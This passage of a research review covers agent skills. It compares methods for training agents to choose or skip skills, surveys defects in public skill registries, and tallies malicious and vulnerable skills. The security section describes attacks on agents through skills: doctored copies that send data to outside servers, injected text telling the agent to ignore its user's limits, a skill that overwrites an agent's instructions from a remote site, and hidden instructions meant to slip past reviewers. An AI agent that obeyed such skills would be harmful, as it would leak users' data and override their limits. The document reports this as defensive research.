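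The share of trials in which the agent read a misleading skill rose from 61.8% to 69.6% after training on outcome reward alone and fell to 21.8% with SkillGate. Li, Jiao and colleagues say in one place that these rates cover the 385 trials and in another that they cover a subset of 280. The rates probably cover the subset, since those on Claw-Eval tasks outside it are clearly lower.

The next table compares places to assign the extra credit for selection, using the 280-trial subset (70 tasks, four trials each). All the models except the one in the first row had the same amount of reinforcement learning.

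| Where the selection credit goes | Pass rate | Read the correct skill | Read a misleading skill | Skills read per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.1% | 37.9% | 61.8% | 1.34 |
| Nowhere (outcome reward alone) | 42.1% | 54.3% | 69.6% | 1.88 |
| All attempts in the group | 41.8% | 33.6% | 47.5% | 1.23 |
| Every token of the attempt | 41.8% | 47.9% | 55.4% | 1.33 |
| The skill's name, at the first correct read | 45.0% | 80.0% | 32.5% | 1.26 |
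| The skill's name, if it is the only read and correct (SkillGate) | 50.0% | 83.9% | 21.8% | 1.11 |

Credit substantially changed the model's choice of skill only when it went to the tokens that name the skill. Credit shared across a whole group of attempts can't separate those that chose well from those that didn't, and credit spread over an attempt mostly goes to its other tokens. Another variant excluded read requests from the outcome credit but gave them no other credit, and its misleading reads rose to 73.6%. Protecting the choice from bad credit is therefore not enough without also supplying good credit.

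The evidence for the single-read rule is weaker. On 147 Claw-Eval tasks outside the subset, the version that credits the first correct read passed 65.3%, compared with 61.2% for SkillGate and 57.8% for outcome reward alone. Each task was run once, so SkillGate passed six fewer tasks than the first-correct-read version. None of the training tasks came from Claw-Eval, so these results are also the clearest test of whether learning to choose skills transfers to new tasks. SkillGate chose better than outcome reward alone, with misleading reads in 15.0% of trials compared with 53.7%, but it passed only five more tasks.

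The rule also works only for tasks with one correct skill. SkillsBench tasks often supply several, and an agent that opened two skills it needed would lose credit for both.

Li, Jiao and colleagues ran training only once for each method. SkillGate leads outcome reward by 7.9 points on the 280 trials, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 14.3. They calculated this interval by resampling tasks, so it accounts for chance in which tasks are in the test but not for chance in training. A second run with a different random seed might come out several points higher or lower.

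The misleading skills are also artificial. If their style differs from that of the skills written as correct answers, a model can learn to recognise the style instead of judging whether a procedure fits the task. The public skills on the slate make this somewhat less likely, but the study includes no separate test with naturally occurring lookalikes. The training also relies on the description being honest, so it does not protect against a doctored copy of the correct skill.

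### Prompts, routers and larger models

Li, Jiao and colleagues tested several simpler alternatives to reinforcement learning, using the fine-tuned model from before that stage. In three of them, a router (a separate model) chose one skill, and the fine-tuned model received only that skill instead of the slate of 16.

| What the agent saw | Router's choice correct | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 skills | – | 37.1% |
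| All 16, plus an instruction to read only one | – | 35.0% |
| One skill chosen by the fine-tuned 9B model | 60.0% | 40.7% |
| One skill chosen by Qwen3.5-27B | 68.6% | 36.8% |
| One skill chosen by a reranker | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| The correct skill only | 100% | 48.2% |

The standard prompt already told the agent to read no more than one skill up front. With the added instruction, the agent read 1.35 skills per trial instead of 1.34. The researchers conclude that the problem isn't a failure to follow instructions, but the experiment mainly shows that repeating an ignored instruction doesn't help.

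The reranker did worst, which Li, Jiao and colleagues suggest is because it scores each candidate separately, without comparing similar ones. The larger router chose skills better than the smaller one, but the agent passed fewer tasks with the larger router's choices. The difference in passes was eleven trials out of 280 and could be chance.

SkillGate's 50.0% is higher than all of these, including the 48.2% with only the correct skill. The comparison favors SkillGate, because it had also trained on carrying out tasks and the model in the router tests hadn't. When SkillGate was also shown only the correct skill, it passed 52.9%, 4.7 points more than the other model. Over a third of SkillGate's total gain of 12.9 points may therefore come from better work after the choice. A fairer comparison would combine a router with the model trained on outcomes, but the study doesn't include that test.

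Training only the choice of skill also has limits. One version learned by imitation to open the correct skill on its first turn. It read that skill in 71.4% of trials but passed only 44.7% of the full 385. The model trained on outcomes passed more, although it chose skills much less accurately.

Li, Jiao and colleagues also tested six much larger models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, without training them. The share of trials in which they read the correct skill ranged from 16.1% for Qwen3.5-397B to 45.7% for Kimi K2.6. Four of the six still passed 60% to 61% of trials, more than SkillGate, so general ability made up for many missed skills. These models mostly read too little, as the models Liu, Chen and Zhang tested did with long lists, and they opened misleading skills in only 11% to 28% of trials. They also used a different interface for tool calls, so small differences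 in pass rate are hard to interpret. The experiment included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### Learning when to skip

In the example of four attempts, the one that read nothing earned no selection credit. Li, Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reward an agent for reading no skills. Every slate in their tasks includes a correct skill, so reading none is never the right choice. The trained model read at least one skill in 98.2% of trials, and it is unknown how it would behave if the library had nothing suitable.

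*Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelSkill, a method that trains models to make this decision. Some of its skills return text for the agent to read, like a SKILL.md file, and others carry out a fixed series of actions when called.

Chen, Lin and colleagues first compared 513 pairs of runs, each on the same task with and without access to skills. Access turned a failure into a success in 13.5% of the pairs and a success into a failure in 8.4%, though some of these changes are probably noise. It had no clear effect in the other 78.2%. The skills in the harmful cases matched the request about as closely as those in the helpful ones, with average embedding similarities of 0.719 and 0.721, so a relevance threshold couldn't have filtered out the harmful skills.

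In one harmful case, a user wanted to buy 100 shares at a limit of $150. The agent placed the order when it had no skills, but with them it opened a stock-order skill, looked up the current price of $227.16 and used that instead, and the account didn't have enough money. The skill was relevant, but the agent already had what it needed to place the order.

To create training examples, SelSkill stops a run at a point where the model is unsure what to write next. It measures this by entropy,

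H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token v. Entropy is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. From that point, the software continues the run in two ways, forcing the model to use a particular skill in one branch and to skip it in the other, and lets both play out to the end.

If only one branch succeeds, it becomes the preferred example. If both succeed, the shorter one is preferred, which teaches the model to leave out skills that add nothing. If both fail, the software discards the pair. Training makes the preferred branch more likely relative to the other, but it compares only the first three turns after the split, where the decision has its most direct effect. SelSkill also adds pairs of complete runs, one successful and one failed, so that the model learns to finish tasks. The method doesn't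 require anyone to label the correct skills.

| Model and benchmark | No skills | Skills, before SelSkill | Skills, after SelSkill | Skill calls per task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 78.9% | 75.8% | 86.7% | 2.55 → 0.44 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 66.4% | 69.5% | 77.3% | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| Qwen3-14B, BFCL (calling software functions) | 14.1% | 18.5% | 24.2% | 0.73 → 1.01 |

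With training, the larger ALFWorld model went from doing slightly worse with skills to doing clearly better, while using them about a sixth as often. On BFCL, the trained model used skills more often than before, so SelSkill doesn't simply reduce skill use. The share of its calls that were valid and ran without error also rose, from 44.0% to 73.5%.

The comparison without skills is a little unfair, because that model had no SelSkill training and might have improved from the extra practice. Still, the forced comparisons seem to help. After one round on ALFWorld, the full method scored 82.8%, while a version trained only on pairs of complete runs scored 75.0%. The final scores may be slightly too high, because Chen, Lin and colleagues stopped each model after two or three rounds, when usable pairs were running out, and another round would have lowered the scores by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

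Some of the judgement carried over to new skills. The researchers gave the BFCL model a set of Wikipedia search skills and asked it factual questions from the PopQA benchmark. For well-known subjects, it searched 57% of the time, compared with 78% before SelSkill, and its accuracy rose from 58.4% to 60.2%. For obscure subjects, it still searched 87% of the time.

### Two more tests of outcome reward

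*Skill or Skip?* also tests plain reinforcement learning separately, and the results support the diagnosis in SkillGate. Chen, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld with GRPO, once with skills available and once without. In the run with skills, skill calls per task fell from 11.1 to 1.3 in the first five steps, rose to 12.3 by step 15 and fell to 1.8 by step 20. The model with skills was ahead at step 25, but after 40 steps it passed 59.3% of tasks, while the model without skills passed 79.7%.

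Training can reward an agent for calling a skill it doesn't need. In one attempt, the agent had to put a tomato on a microwave, which takes about six steps. It called a skill for heating objects, put the tomato down on a counter, called the skill twice more without success, and finished after 18 steps. Because the agent completed the task, the reward also counted in favour of the useless calls.

However, this run rewarded skill use as well as outcomes. The model earned 10 points for finishing the task and 1 point each time a skill ran without error, and that extra point could itself have encouraged the model to call skills it didn't need. *CIPO* (2026) reports a different problem in Qwen2.5-7B, whose use of skills stayed close to its starting level under ordinary GRPO. The skills in that paper are ready-made sequences of tool calls, so the finding may not apply to instruction files.

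### A noise test with unrelated skills

Chen, Lin and colleagues also tested whether a longer list of skills would make the trained BFCL model perform worse. They added skills for subjects such as calendars, music streaming and fitness to its usual 18.

| Skills on the list | Pass rate | Calls to an added skill |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 24.2% | – |
| 28 | 24.2% | 0 of 301 |
| 38 | 25.4% | 5 of 250 |
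| 68 | 21.4% | 0 of 263 |

The model almost never used an added skill, which the researchers describe as strong robustness to irrelevant or low-quality skills. Every added skill covers a subject unrelated to the tasks, so the test supports at most the claim about irrelevant skills. It doesn't include poor skills on relevant subjects. Unrelated distractors were also the easiest kind in SkillCoach, and even untrained models seldom opened random ones in the experiment by Liu, Chen and Zhang. The results have no row for the BFCL model before SelSkill, so we can't tell whether the training made any difference here.

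SkillGate's slate is a much harder test of the same ability, because five of its 16 skills resemble the correct one. Li, Jiao and colleagues adapted SelSkill's preference training to that slate and got a pass rate of 46.2%, but the model read misleading skills in 51.8% of trials. They changed the training pairs to favor the correct skill over each misleading one, which leaves out the choice to skip, so the result is weak evidence about SelSkill itself.

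### Credit without a known correct skill

SkillGate requires a known correct skill for every training task, and providing these takes work even on a small scale. Li, Jiao and colleagues had inherited unverified "correct" skills for the 147 extra Claw-Eval tasks. They checked each skill against its task and repaired recurring errors, including wrong web addresses for services, mishandled dates and missing deliverables.

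*Two Birds with One Stone* (2026) gives two reasons for training a model to retrieve skills on outcome reward alone. Labels for the correct skill are hard to get in large numbers, and rewarding one particular skill may stop the model from finding others that work just as well. The second objection also applies to SkillGate, which gives negative credit for reading a public skill on the slate even if that skill solves the task. SkillRet's uncorrected answer key penalised duplicates in a similar way.

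Comparing matched runs removes the need for an answer key. *TalentRL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the model pick a broad strategy for each task, such as identifying an intermediate person or place before answering the question. The strategy influences which skills a search returns. To judge the strategy, the researchers rerun the task with no skills, with fewer skills, and without the strategy. If the original run scores higher than these reruns, the tokens that named the strategy get positive credit. The rest of the run receives the ordinary group-relative advantage.

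On seven question-answering benchmarks, TalentRL averaged 0.7 to 1.2 points more than the best competing method, depending on the model. But the competing methods started from weaker versions of the same models. Before any reinforcement learning, TalentRL's versions already scored 1.3 to 3.7 points higher, which is more than the final lead. The experiment also didn't involve choosing one skill from several similar ones.

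Matched runs give noisy estimates. In *SkillScaffold*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated each skill's benefit twice, independently, as the average score with the skill minus the average score without it. With one run per condition, the two estimates disagreed about whether the skill helped or hurt in 23% of cases. With eight runs per condition, they still disagreed in 16%. Testing four skills eight times each, plus eight runs without a skill, takes 40 runs per task, and even then all four skills tied on 45% of tasks.

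Zhong and colleagues estimate a skill's value with less computation by reusing recorded runs. They measure the probability the model assigns to the text of a run with and without the skill in its context. A skill scores well if it makes successful runs more probable and failed runs less so, and the agent uses no skill when no candidate has a positive score. This option is based on the finding that adding a skill lowered the model's task score on average when it already passed most of its attempts unaided. The model writes these skills for itself during training and stops using them afterwards, but the finding applies beyond such temporary skills.

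A developer who can't retrain a model could apply the same idea outside the model. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes SkillApt, which records matched runs with and without each skill for each model and uses these records to decide whether to show the skill to the agent, without changing the model or the skill files. The records become more reliable as runs accumulate, but a newly published skill has none, and a new model needs its own.

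## Surveys of the quality of public skills

Most published skills have no record of matched runs, so evidence about their quality comes mainly from corpus surveys. Researchers download skill files from registries and GitHub, have a program, a language model or a person check each file for chosen features (such as a missing description), and count the results. Surveys can cover far more skills than anyone could test with an agent, but the counts only describe the files. Researchers still need experiments to show whether incomplete descriptions make agents choose skills less well.

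Surveys also cover only public files. They would not include the wholesaler's own library, and they do not show whether private skills are better or worse on average.

### Listings, distinct skills and skills in use

*Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) counted 2,179 skills on the registry skills.sh on 16 January 2026 and 40,285 on 5 February. Nearly a quarter of the new ones appeared on 25 January alone, when the open-source agent OpenClaw was becoming popular on GitHub. The dates show when a skill first appeared on the site, not when someone wrote it, so some of the growth may come from older skills that the registry had only just listed.

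Later totals are much larger. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported more than 90,000 skills on skills.sh and 700,000 on SkillsMP, another registry. By October, skills.sh had reached the million that Anthropic cited. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, put SkillsMP at over 2 million listings, four times as many as six months earlier. Adding these totals would count many skills more than once, because the same skill can appear on several sites.

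*Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that a search of four marketplaces with 110 software-engineering terms had returned 775,790 skills by June 2026. Only 13,564 passed the filters, the last of which required two methods to agree that a skill was relevant.

Ling and colleagues found that 46.3% of skills had the same name as at least one other, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. This is an imperfect measure of duplication, because two skills called `code-review` may have different contents, and a copy may have a new name.

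Zhu, Guo and colleagues compared the files of 137,470 skills from SkillsMP and found that 20,016 (14.6%) were redundant exact copies. Their detector, which compares metadata, prose and code separately, matched 66.8% of the skills with at least one other, usually by a different author. One copy of a spreadsheet skill keeps the original workflow but adds an instruction to load a file from the copier's personal set-up. Other users who install the copy probably won't have that file.

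Zhu, Guo and colleagues estimate that the collection contains 56,043 distinct concepts, which is probably far too low. They count skills as one concept if a chain of similar pairs connects them, and the largest group connected this way contains 61,651 skills, or 45% of the collection. The other 75,819 skills make up 56,042 concepts, so they repeat each other much less. False matches can also join unrelated skills. The collection contains about 9.4 billion possible pairs, so one false match per 10,000 pairs would create almost as many links as the 1.06 million the detector found. The researchers checked the detector on a benchmark of 300 pairs, which is too few to measure an error rate that small.

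Duplicates seem to arise mostly when people republish each other's work. *SkillCenter* (2026), which describes a large skill library, reports duplicates in bundles taken from the community but almost none in the parts that an automated pipeline built from source documents.

Counts of published skills also do not measure use. Software engineering accounts for 54.7% of the skills in the count by Ling and colleagues. Web-search skills make up only 1.4% but have by far the highest average number of installs, at 1,268 per skill. In a later copy of the skills.sh listings, 58,311 of 123,319 English-language skills had at least ten downloads a week. Neither installs nor downloads show whether an agent ever opened the skill.

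### What two surveys count as a defect

Hong, Imani and Ahmed (July 2026) started from that later copy in *From Anatomy to Smells*. They kept English-language skills with at least ten weekly downloads from repositories with at least 8,000 GitHub stars. They then removed repeated names and drew one skill from each repository, which left 238 files they could retrieve. The sample represents skills from popular projects, not public skills in general.

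To define good practice, Hong and colleagues searched Google for guides to writing skills and examined the first 50 results. They kept 29, including vendors' documentation and blog posts. Where the guides disagreed, the researchers accepted a recommendation only if more than half of the guides that discussed it supported it. This produced 26 recommendations, and they call a departure from any of them a "skill smell".

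The table shows the most common departures and a few others. A detector marked all 238 files, and human reviewers labelled a random 53 of them.

| Departure from the advice | Detector, 238 files | Reviewers, 53 files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to discourage the agent from skipping steps | 94% | 98% |
| Critical warnings not under a clear heading | 81% | 57% |
| No planning or checking stage before complex work | 78% | 66% |
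| No way for the agent to ask a person | 77% | 72% |
| No way to track progress | 71% | 89% |
| No common pitfalls and their solutions | 71% | 57% |
| No check of the output | 69% | 81% |
| No decision tree for choosing an approach | 69% | 64% |
| No guardrail against unsuitable or impossible tasks | 67% | 53% |
| No script for work that a script does better | 66% | 70% |
| A rigid series of commands | 62% | 60% |
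| Low-level detail that belongs in another file | 46% | 34% |
| No example | 34% | 32% |
| Description lacks purpose, trigger or keywords | 32% | 34% |
| No template for a required output format | 25% | 57% |
| Several tools offered with no default | 8% | 36% |

The average file had 10.5 departures, and only one file had none. Excessive length was rare, with only one body over 5,000 words.

Two of the researchers labelled the 53 files and settled their disagreements by discussion, but they don't report how often they had agreed beforehand. For 21 of the 26 departures, the detector was a language model, Qwen3.6-27B. Compared with the human labels, its precision was 0.79, so about a fifth of the departures it reported were wrong. Its recall and F1 score were both 0.78. Because most of these departures are very common, a detector that always answered "yes" would do almost as well, with an F1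 score of about 0.75 if the average weights each departure by how often the reviewers found it.

Individual percentages can be further off. For buried warnings, missing templates and tools without a default, the detector's figures differ from the reviewers' by 24 to 32 percentage points, which is too much to be explained by chance in sampling the 53 files.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, ran 31 automatic checks on 138,133 distinct public files and found at least one defect in 91.8%. One repository supplied about an eighth of the files. They also report that 89.3% violate the official specification, though each of the two required fields is present in over 98% of the files, and the most common failures concern recommendations and style. Over half the files (52.3%) don't say when to use the skill, 44.3% repeat the skill's name as a heading,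 and 32.1% contain too many inline examples. The `invoice-matching` skill would probably fail the check on headings. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading their result as "92% of skills are broken".

The surveys don't fully agree on good practice. Zhang and colleagues count too many examples as a defect, while Hong and colleagues count a lack of examples as one. The files that Zhang and colleagues present as exemplary include a 24-line skill from the React software project that contains only commands and common mistakes. It would probably lose marks under Hong and colleagues' criteria because it has no decision tree or progress tracking.

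Hong and colleagues don't settle whether these departures make agents perform worse, and argue by analogy from research on prompts and other agent systems. For most rows in the table, the evidence therefore shows only that skill authors don't follow common advice. A few defects have a measured effect. Fixed paths in templates misled agents in SWE-Skills-Bench, and very similar skills made selection harder in SkillCoach. Other tests have examined poor descriptions and unnecessary text.

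### Rewriting a poor description

Estimates of how many skills lack a description differ widely. In *SkillReducer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 26.4% of 55,315 skills from GitHub in March had no description, but Zhang and colleagues, whose files also came mainly from GitHub, found that 98.1% had one. Elsewhere, Gao and colleagues give 26.4% as the share of skills with a missing or too short description, which may explain part of the gap. The two teams may also have parsed the frontmatter differently.

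Zhang and colleagues used a keyword search over 20,000 skills to test the effect of weak descriptions. They wrote queries from each skill's repository metadata and searched only the descriptions. The search put the right skill first for 88.5% of skills with sound descriptions and 82.6% of those with defective ones. With queries based only on names and file paths, the figures were 26.7% and 24.3%. The differences are modest, and a model that matches by meaning might narrow them. In the SkillRouter experiment, better descriptions improved search much more, though under favourable conditions.

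In one of the examples that Hong and colleagues give, a skill called `bench` has the description "Run benchmark and analyze PDF parsing performance". If the skill measures the speed and accuracy of one project's parser, a more useful version might be:

```
name: pdf-parser-benchmark
description: Measures the speed and accuracy of this project's PDF parser.
  Use when the user asks whether a code change made parsing slower or
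  less accurate. Not for extracting text from a PDF.
```

The second sentence covers questions like "Did my change slow down the parser?", which don't mention a benchmark. The third is an instruction to leave the skill closed when someone only wants the text of a PDF, a request the old description could easily match. The longer name still shows what the skill does if the harness shortens the description.

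The exact words "Use when" may matter less than information about when a skill applies. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 1.83 defects in skills that use the "Use when" pattern and 3.00 in others, but part of that gap exists because they count a missing trigger as a defect. Gao and colleagues cut a marketing skill's description from 87 tokens to 32 by removing its entire "Use when" list, since the remaining terms already implied those situations. Their method accepts a shorter description only if Claude Code still opens the skill for the test requests that triggered it before. Zhang and colleagues would presumably still count the shorter version as defective.

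Of the 600 skills in the trimming experiment, 64 failed to trigger even with their original descriptions. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model no longer needed these skills, but poor descriptions would produce the same result.

### Surplus text and the effect of cutting it

Gao and colleagues also had a language model sort 15,107 passages from the bodies of 90 skills. It classed 38.5% as core rules, 40.7% as background, 12.9% as examples, 7.6% as templates and 0.3% as plain repetition. Background and examples aren't necessarily superfluous. The skills came in equal numbers from GitHub, a curated marketplace and developer forums, so these shares don't represent public skills as a whole.

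Gao and colleagues' tool, SkillReducer, condenses a skill's core rules and moves the rest to separate files that the agent can open if needed. They tested it on 600 skills with five generated tasks per skill, using Qwen3.5 as the agent. The average score was 0.684 without a skill, 0.722 with the original and 0.742 with the trimmed version, whose body was 39% shorter on average. Trimming raised the score for 25.3% of the skills and lowered it for 14.0%.

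This two-point gain is weak evidence that shorter skills work better. When a trimmed skill did worse on a task, the software restored the text that seemed to be missing and ran the same tasks again, which gave the trimmed versions an advantage. In two smaller comparisons with 50 skills each, the trimmed versions scored slightly below the originals, at 0.909 against 0.921 and 0.926 against 0.939.

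A separate check with SkillsBench tasks found no loss in performance, but the agent passed 86 of 87 tasks even without skills. That is far more than in SkillsBench's own trials, so this version of the test was apparently much easier and could hardly have revealed a loss. It is safer to conclude that authors can often move much of a skill's text out of the body with little loss in performance.

The choice of text to remove matters more than the amount. In one of the 50-skill comparisons, Gao and colleagues also shortened each skill to the same length by cutting off the end, which lowered the score to 0.791. Removing sentences at random lowered it to 0.694. When SkillReducer caused a failure, it was often because a rule had appeared only in an example. For instance, if the invoice skill showed the required date format only in a sample row, moving that row to another file could leave the agent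 to guess the format.

Surplus text also slows agents down. Zhang and colleagues cite a GitHub complaint that 28 plugin skills, totalling 34,000 tokens, caused start-up delays of more than four minutes.

### Dead listings and outdated skills

Zhu, Guo and colleagues tried to download 196,134 skills listed on SkillsMP and retrieved 155,547. The other 21% were unavailable because their owners had deleted the repositories or made them private.

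Copies can also miss later corrections. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) reports that 53% of skills were not updated after adoption. Some of these may still be current, since a simple checklist may need no changes for years. Zhang and colleagues found fixed model names, platform-specific paths or operating-system commands in 5.8% of files, and Hong and colleagues found time-sensitive information in about 3%. Such details can become outdated, but the surveys didn't check how many already had.

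*How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) reports that when authors do revise their skills, they mostly refine or complete the instructions, while verification, error recovery and security remain underdeveloped. Hong and colleagues followed 142 skills with more than one version and found no sign that departures from the advice became rarer over time. But the full set of 142 existed only in the last seven of the 35 weeks they studied, and in earlier weeks, new skills joining the set could have changed the percentages.

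*Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that an outdated skill may produce no error message. Suppose an update to the wholesaler's accounting software removes tax from the amounts in its order list. The script `match.py` still runs, but it reports correct invoices as mismatches. Checking SKILL.md wouldn't reveal the fault, because the change happened in the accounting software. Gao and colleagues found scripts in 8.3% of their GitHub skills but didn't analyze them, and the surveys by Zhang and Hong also examined only SKILL.md files, so none of the three surveys shows how many bundled scripts still work.

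## Counts of malicious and vulnerable skills

Security researchers have searched the registries that quality surveys cover for skills that could do damage. They separately count vulnerable skills, which have a weakness that somebody could exploit whatever their authors intended, and malicious skills, which their authors built to do harm.

Suppose `match.py` in the wholesaler's invoice skill installs the newest version of a spreadsheet library each time it runs. The skill is vulnerable but not malicious, because anyone who takes over that library can run code on the wholesaler's computer. The doctored copy that sends the invoices to an outside server is malicious. A reviewer can't always tell which kind a skill is from its files alone, since a legitimate backup skill also uploads files.

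A skill can have a serious weakness without being malicious. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, describe a skill from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It makes the agent check the site every few hours for a new version and overwrite its own instructions with whatever the site returns. Whoever controls the site could therefore give new instructions to the agents of 1.5 million users, by the researchers' estimate.

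### Risky patterns in a quarter of skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) conducted the first large study of weaknesses in skills, *Agent Skills in the Wild*, in the format's early months. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from SkillsMP and a second registry, skills.rest. After they removed duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, 31,132 remained.

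Simple rules and ready-made text classifiers first flagged 12,847 candidates. The rules looked for patterns such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked whether the pattern in each candidate was dangerous in context. After this step, 8,126 skills (26.1% of all skills scanned) were still classified as vulnerable.

| Type of weakness | Example | Skills | Share |
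|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Sending the user's access keys to an outside address | 4,133 | 13.3% |
| Privilege escalation | Running commands as administrator without good reason | 3,671 | 11.8% |
| Supply chain | Installing software without fixing its version | 2,296 | 7.4% |
| Prompt injection | Telling the agent to ignore its user's limits | 209 | 0.7% |

Some skills appear in more than one row. Nearly half of the vulnerable skills had only low-severity patterns, such as software without a fixed version.

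To check the scanner, two researchers labelled 200 skills without seeing its results. They judged 63 to be vulnerable. The scanner caught 52 of these and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137, so its precision was 86.7% (52 of 60) and its recall 82.5% (52 of 63). A standard formula corrects the overall share for both kinds of error:

true share = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1),

where p is the share of skills flagged, r is the recall and s is the share of sound skills that the scanner passes, here 94.2%. The result is (0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) = 26.5%, so the missed skills and the false alarms almost cancel out. Allowing for the small sample and for differences between runs of the model, the researchers estimate a range of 23% to 30%.

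The correction assumes that the human labels are right, but "vulnerable" is a broad label that can cover legitimate tools. A security testing tool, for example, has to search for passwords. The scanner flagged 67.4% of the security skills in a smaller sample, and when the researchers reviewed 60 flagged ones, about two thirds looked like legitimate tools. It also flagged 40.6% of skills with scripts but only 24.2% of those without. Scripts add risk, but they also give the rules more code to match. Liu, Wang and colleagues advise readers to treat the 26.1% as patterns that deserve review.

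The study also gives a rough first indication of how many skills are malicious. The scanner found a high-severity pattern in 1,619 skills (5.2%), which the researchers say strongly suggests malicious intent. However, they had assigned severity to the patterns in advance, without evidence about any particular author. When they examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malicious intent in 23, or 0.07% of the collection. This is a minimum, because they didn't review the other high-severity skills in the same way.

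### From suspicion to confirmation

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Yi Liu and a partly different team (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to count only deliberate attacks. They collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries in January 2026, then narrowed these to 4,287 candidates by checking the code against rules and having a GPT-5.2 agent read the instructions. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, recorded which files and network addresses it used, and saw something suspicious in 762 cases. Two researchers then read the logs and code, and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both considered intentional abuse at least probable. They confirmed 157 skills, or 0.16% of the collection.

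Running a skill can produce stronger evidence than reading it. For example, a fake key sent to an address that the skill never mentions is hard to explain innocently. But a 60-second run misses attacks that start later. The researchers rechecked a tenth of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and classed 1.9% as attacks that need several sessions to unfold. At that rate, all 4,130 would include about 78 such attacks. Another 93.2% of the sample had triggers that never fired during the test. If a tenth of the candidates in that category were hostile, the total number of malicious skills would more than triple.

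The count is also hard to repeat. Two months later, another team could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills, and the published scanning software detected 6 of them when the team reran it. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The removals support the findings somewhat, but a registry has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers have called malicious.

In *MALSKILLS*, that second team, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), relied on reading alone to confirm that skills were malicious. Their detector traces data across files, for instance from a password file named in a configuration to a script that uploads it. It flagged 620 of 150,108 distinct skills from seven registries. Two reviewers examined every flagged skill, with a third to settle disagreements, and judged 400 to be malicious. Many of the others were harmless but did risky things, such as running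 an installer straight from the web.

In a scan of 134,934 skills published in June, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, tried to make detection cheaper. A small model reads the whole skill, and the software measures how much of the model's attention each passage draws. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judges only the top five passages. The researchers also had the same model judge the full text of each skill. Two of them reviewed 359 flags from these two methods:

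| Verdict | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious, posing as an ordinary tool | 82 |
| Malicious, with openly declared intent | 49 |
| Offensive security tool | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Still disputed after review | 121 |

The 82 disguised skills matter most, because a user could install one by mistake. The openly malicious ones often have words like "stealer" in their titles, and the researchers suspect that people published them for testing.

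Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk scanned a historical copy of ClawHub. They confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand but did not have time to review every flag. Snyk says the scan covered 3,984 ClawHub skills.

Other companies have published larger or less specific figures. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that ESET, an antivirus company, analysed about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and flagged around 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as directly malicious. In *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026), VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, refers to an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills.

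JFrog, which stores and scans software packages for other companies, found 969 skills with what it calls high-impact payloads. According to CIO Influence, this was the first time JFrog had tracked malicious skills. *JFrog Report Surfaces Need for Rapid DevSecOps Change in AI Era* gives a total of 18.2 billion artifacts analysed, but these include every kind of file on JFrog's platform, so the total can't be used to calculate the share of skills with such payloads. It is also unclear what counts as a "high-impact payload". JFrog's product documentation, *Scanning AI Agent Skills*, reserves "malicious" for cases with high-confidence proof and uses "suspicious" for behaviour that may be harmless in context.

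| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 from ClawHub, February | 76 | 1.9% | Manual review of some flags |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | About 900,000, first half of 2026 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% | ESET's own classification |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 from seven registries, March | 400 | 0.27% | Manual review of all 620 flags |
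| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from two registries, January | 157 | 0.16% | Test runs, then manual review |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 from three registries, June | 131 | 0.10% | Manual review of 359 flags |
| The same, disguised skills only | 134,934 | 82 | 0.06% | As above |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 submitted skills, October | – | – | – |
| JFrog, in CIO Influence | – | 969 | – | JFrog's own classification |

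VirusTotal's figure is the size of a sample and JFrog's is a number of findings, so neither gives a rate. Submitted files would also be a poor basis for a rate, because the mix of files depends on who submits them.

### Why the shares differ

The highest share in the table is almost twenty times the share that Etteib and colleagues found for all malicious skills, partly because the researchers looked in different places. In the study by Wang and colleagues, ClawHub supplied 37,858 entries before duplicates were removed and 230 of the 400 malicious skills. The registry skills.sh supplied 30,789 entries and only 7 malicious skills. A collection that takes more of its entries from ClawHub will therefore have a higher overall share of malicious skills.

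But the share of malicious skills differs between studies even for ClawHub alone. It was 1.9% in the Snyk study and at least 0.6% in Wang and colleagues' study. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 malicious skills among 30,228 from ClawHub, or 0.16%. The registry grew roughly eightfold between the Snyk study and the other two, so the share would have fallen if attackers had published at a steady pace.

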